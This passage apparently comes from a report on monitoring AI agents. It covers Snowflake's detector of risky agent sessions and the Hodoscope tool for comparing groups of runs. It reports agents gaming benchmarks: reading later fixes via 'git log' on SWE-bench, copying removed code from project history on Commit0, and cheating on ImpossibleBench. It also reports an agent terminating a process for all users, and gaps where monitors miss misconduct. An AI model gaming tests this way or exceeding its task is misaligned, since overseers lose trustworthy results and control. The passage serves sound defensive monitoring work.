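| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unresolved case were dangerous, only 8% of the flags would have been correct. The authorised work included security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, which involve many of the same steps as an attack. Snowflake warned against treating the figures as production accuracy, because the detector had selected the sessions and the reviewers had used a conservative standard. The figures also don't measure recall, since they cover only flagged sessions.

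This detector's low precision shows that a detector designed to recognise danger can still fail to separate danger from authorised work when it lacks information about who is allowed to do what. It doesn't measure how well a normality model would work, because this detector looks for dangerous activity rather than statistical rarity, and the version in the review focused on people using agents for cyber misuse.

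A later version of Snowflake's post omits the 610 sessions and reports other tests. In a three-week trial with about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security by attacking systems, the detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but it issued no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. In about 12,000 runs by engineers, it flagged three people. One case was a real problem, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. In the other two, the detector had flagged software development that resembled a search for machines on a network.

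Snowflake now checks about 18,000 internal runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, at most about 36. The newer results don't replace the earlier precision figure, although they look much better, because the unit changed from sessions to people and the detector's scope now includes agents that exceed a legitimate task. Three language models also reviewed every run in the trials, including those the detector had passed, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed, so any danger that all three models missed would have gone unnoticed.

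### Comparing groups of runs

A company can also compare groups of runs without assuming that any group is good. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) developed a tool that finds actions more common in one group than in the others and shows them to a person. The groups might come from different models on the same tasks or from the same model on different tasks. In deployment, they could be runs from before and after an upgrade.

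Hodoscope first splits each run into tool calls. A language model summarises each call's purpose without names or file paths, so that searching for a function in one program looks like the same search in another. Hodoscope then turns the summaries into embeddings, places them on a two-dimensional map and estimates how densely each group fills each area. For K groups, the difference at point p for group g is

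Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] · Σ f_g′(p)

where f is the density and the sum covers all the other groups. The map shows areas with a positive difference in red. Hodoscope can also put actions in order for review, favouring those from distinctive areas that lie far from the actions already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading the same thing.

One test involved SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. An outdated version of the test environment gave the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 access to later changes to the software, so it could find the correct fix by running "git log", a command that lists a project's recorded changes. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they described the exploit. On Hodoscope's map, however, the 79 "git log" actions formed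 a visible cluster, although they were only 2.0% of the model's 4,006 actions.

Hodoscope also exposed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the designers have removed from a project. The designers had left the removed code in the project's history, and agents copied it. The cluster of copying actions stood out most clearly for MiniMax-M2.5. After the maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. The smaller falls would then represent only two tasks each and could partly be due to chance.

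Zhong and colleagues estimated the effort saved by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed misconduct. The third test used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The "without comparison" column shows the order Hodoscope produces when it favours common actions within one group and ignores the other groups.

| Test | Share of actions that were misconduct | Hodoscope | Without comparison | Random order |
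|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

With Hodoscope, a reviewer had to read 6 to 23 times fewer actions to find the first example of misconduct than when reading in random order. This count assumes that the reviewer recognises misconduct on sight, which Claude failed to do with "git log". It also doesn't measure the work needed to find every kind of misconduct. Processing the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench test cost only about $35.

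The reviewer's findings can then improve an automated judge, though not always. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a judge's prompt, AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.967 to 0.926 for GPT-5.4-mini. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-5.4-mini's recall fell from 86% to 58%. They suggest that the examples may have made the model focus on particular tricks. A company should therefore test such a change before adopting it.

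Hodoscope's main signal is the difference between groups, so it disappears when every group misbehaves alike. If copying old code makes up 17% of every model's actions, and the models copy in the same way, the difference is zero. The results without group comparison suggest that misconduct could still appear early if it forms a dense cluster, as it did on Commit0 and SWE-bench. On ImpossibleBench, where misconduct was rarer, its average position of 62 was only modestly better than random order and varied widely between trials. A single bad run might not form a cluster at all.

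If every model copies code on Commit0, comparing one model's runs there with its runs on a benchmark that has no exposed history could still reveal the habit. But if every model had the same bad habit on every task, no comparison between groups of runs would reveal it. Finding it would then require a written rule or people reading runs that no monitor had flagged.
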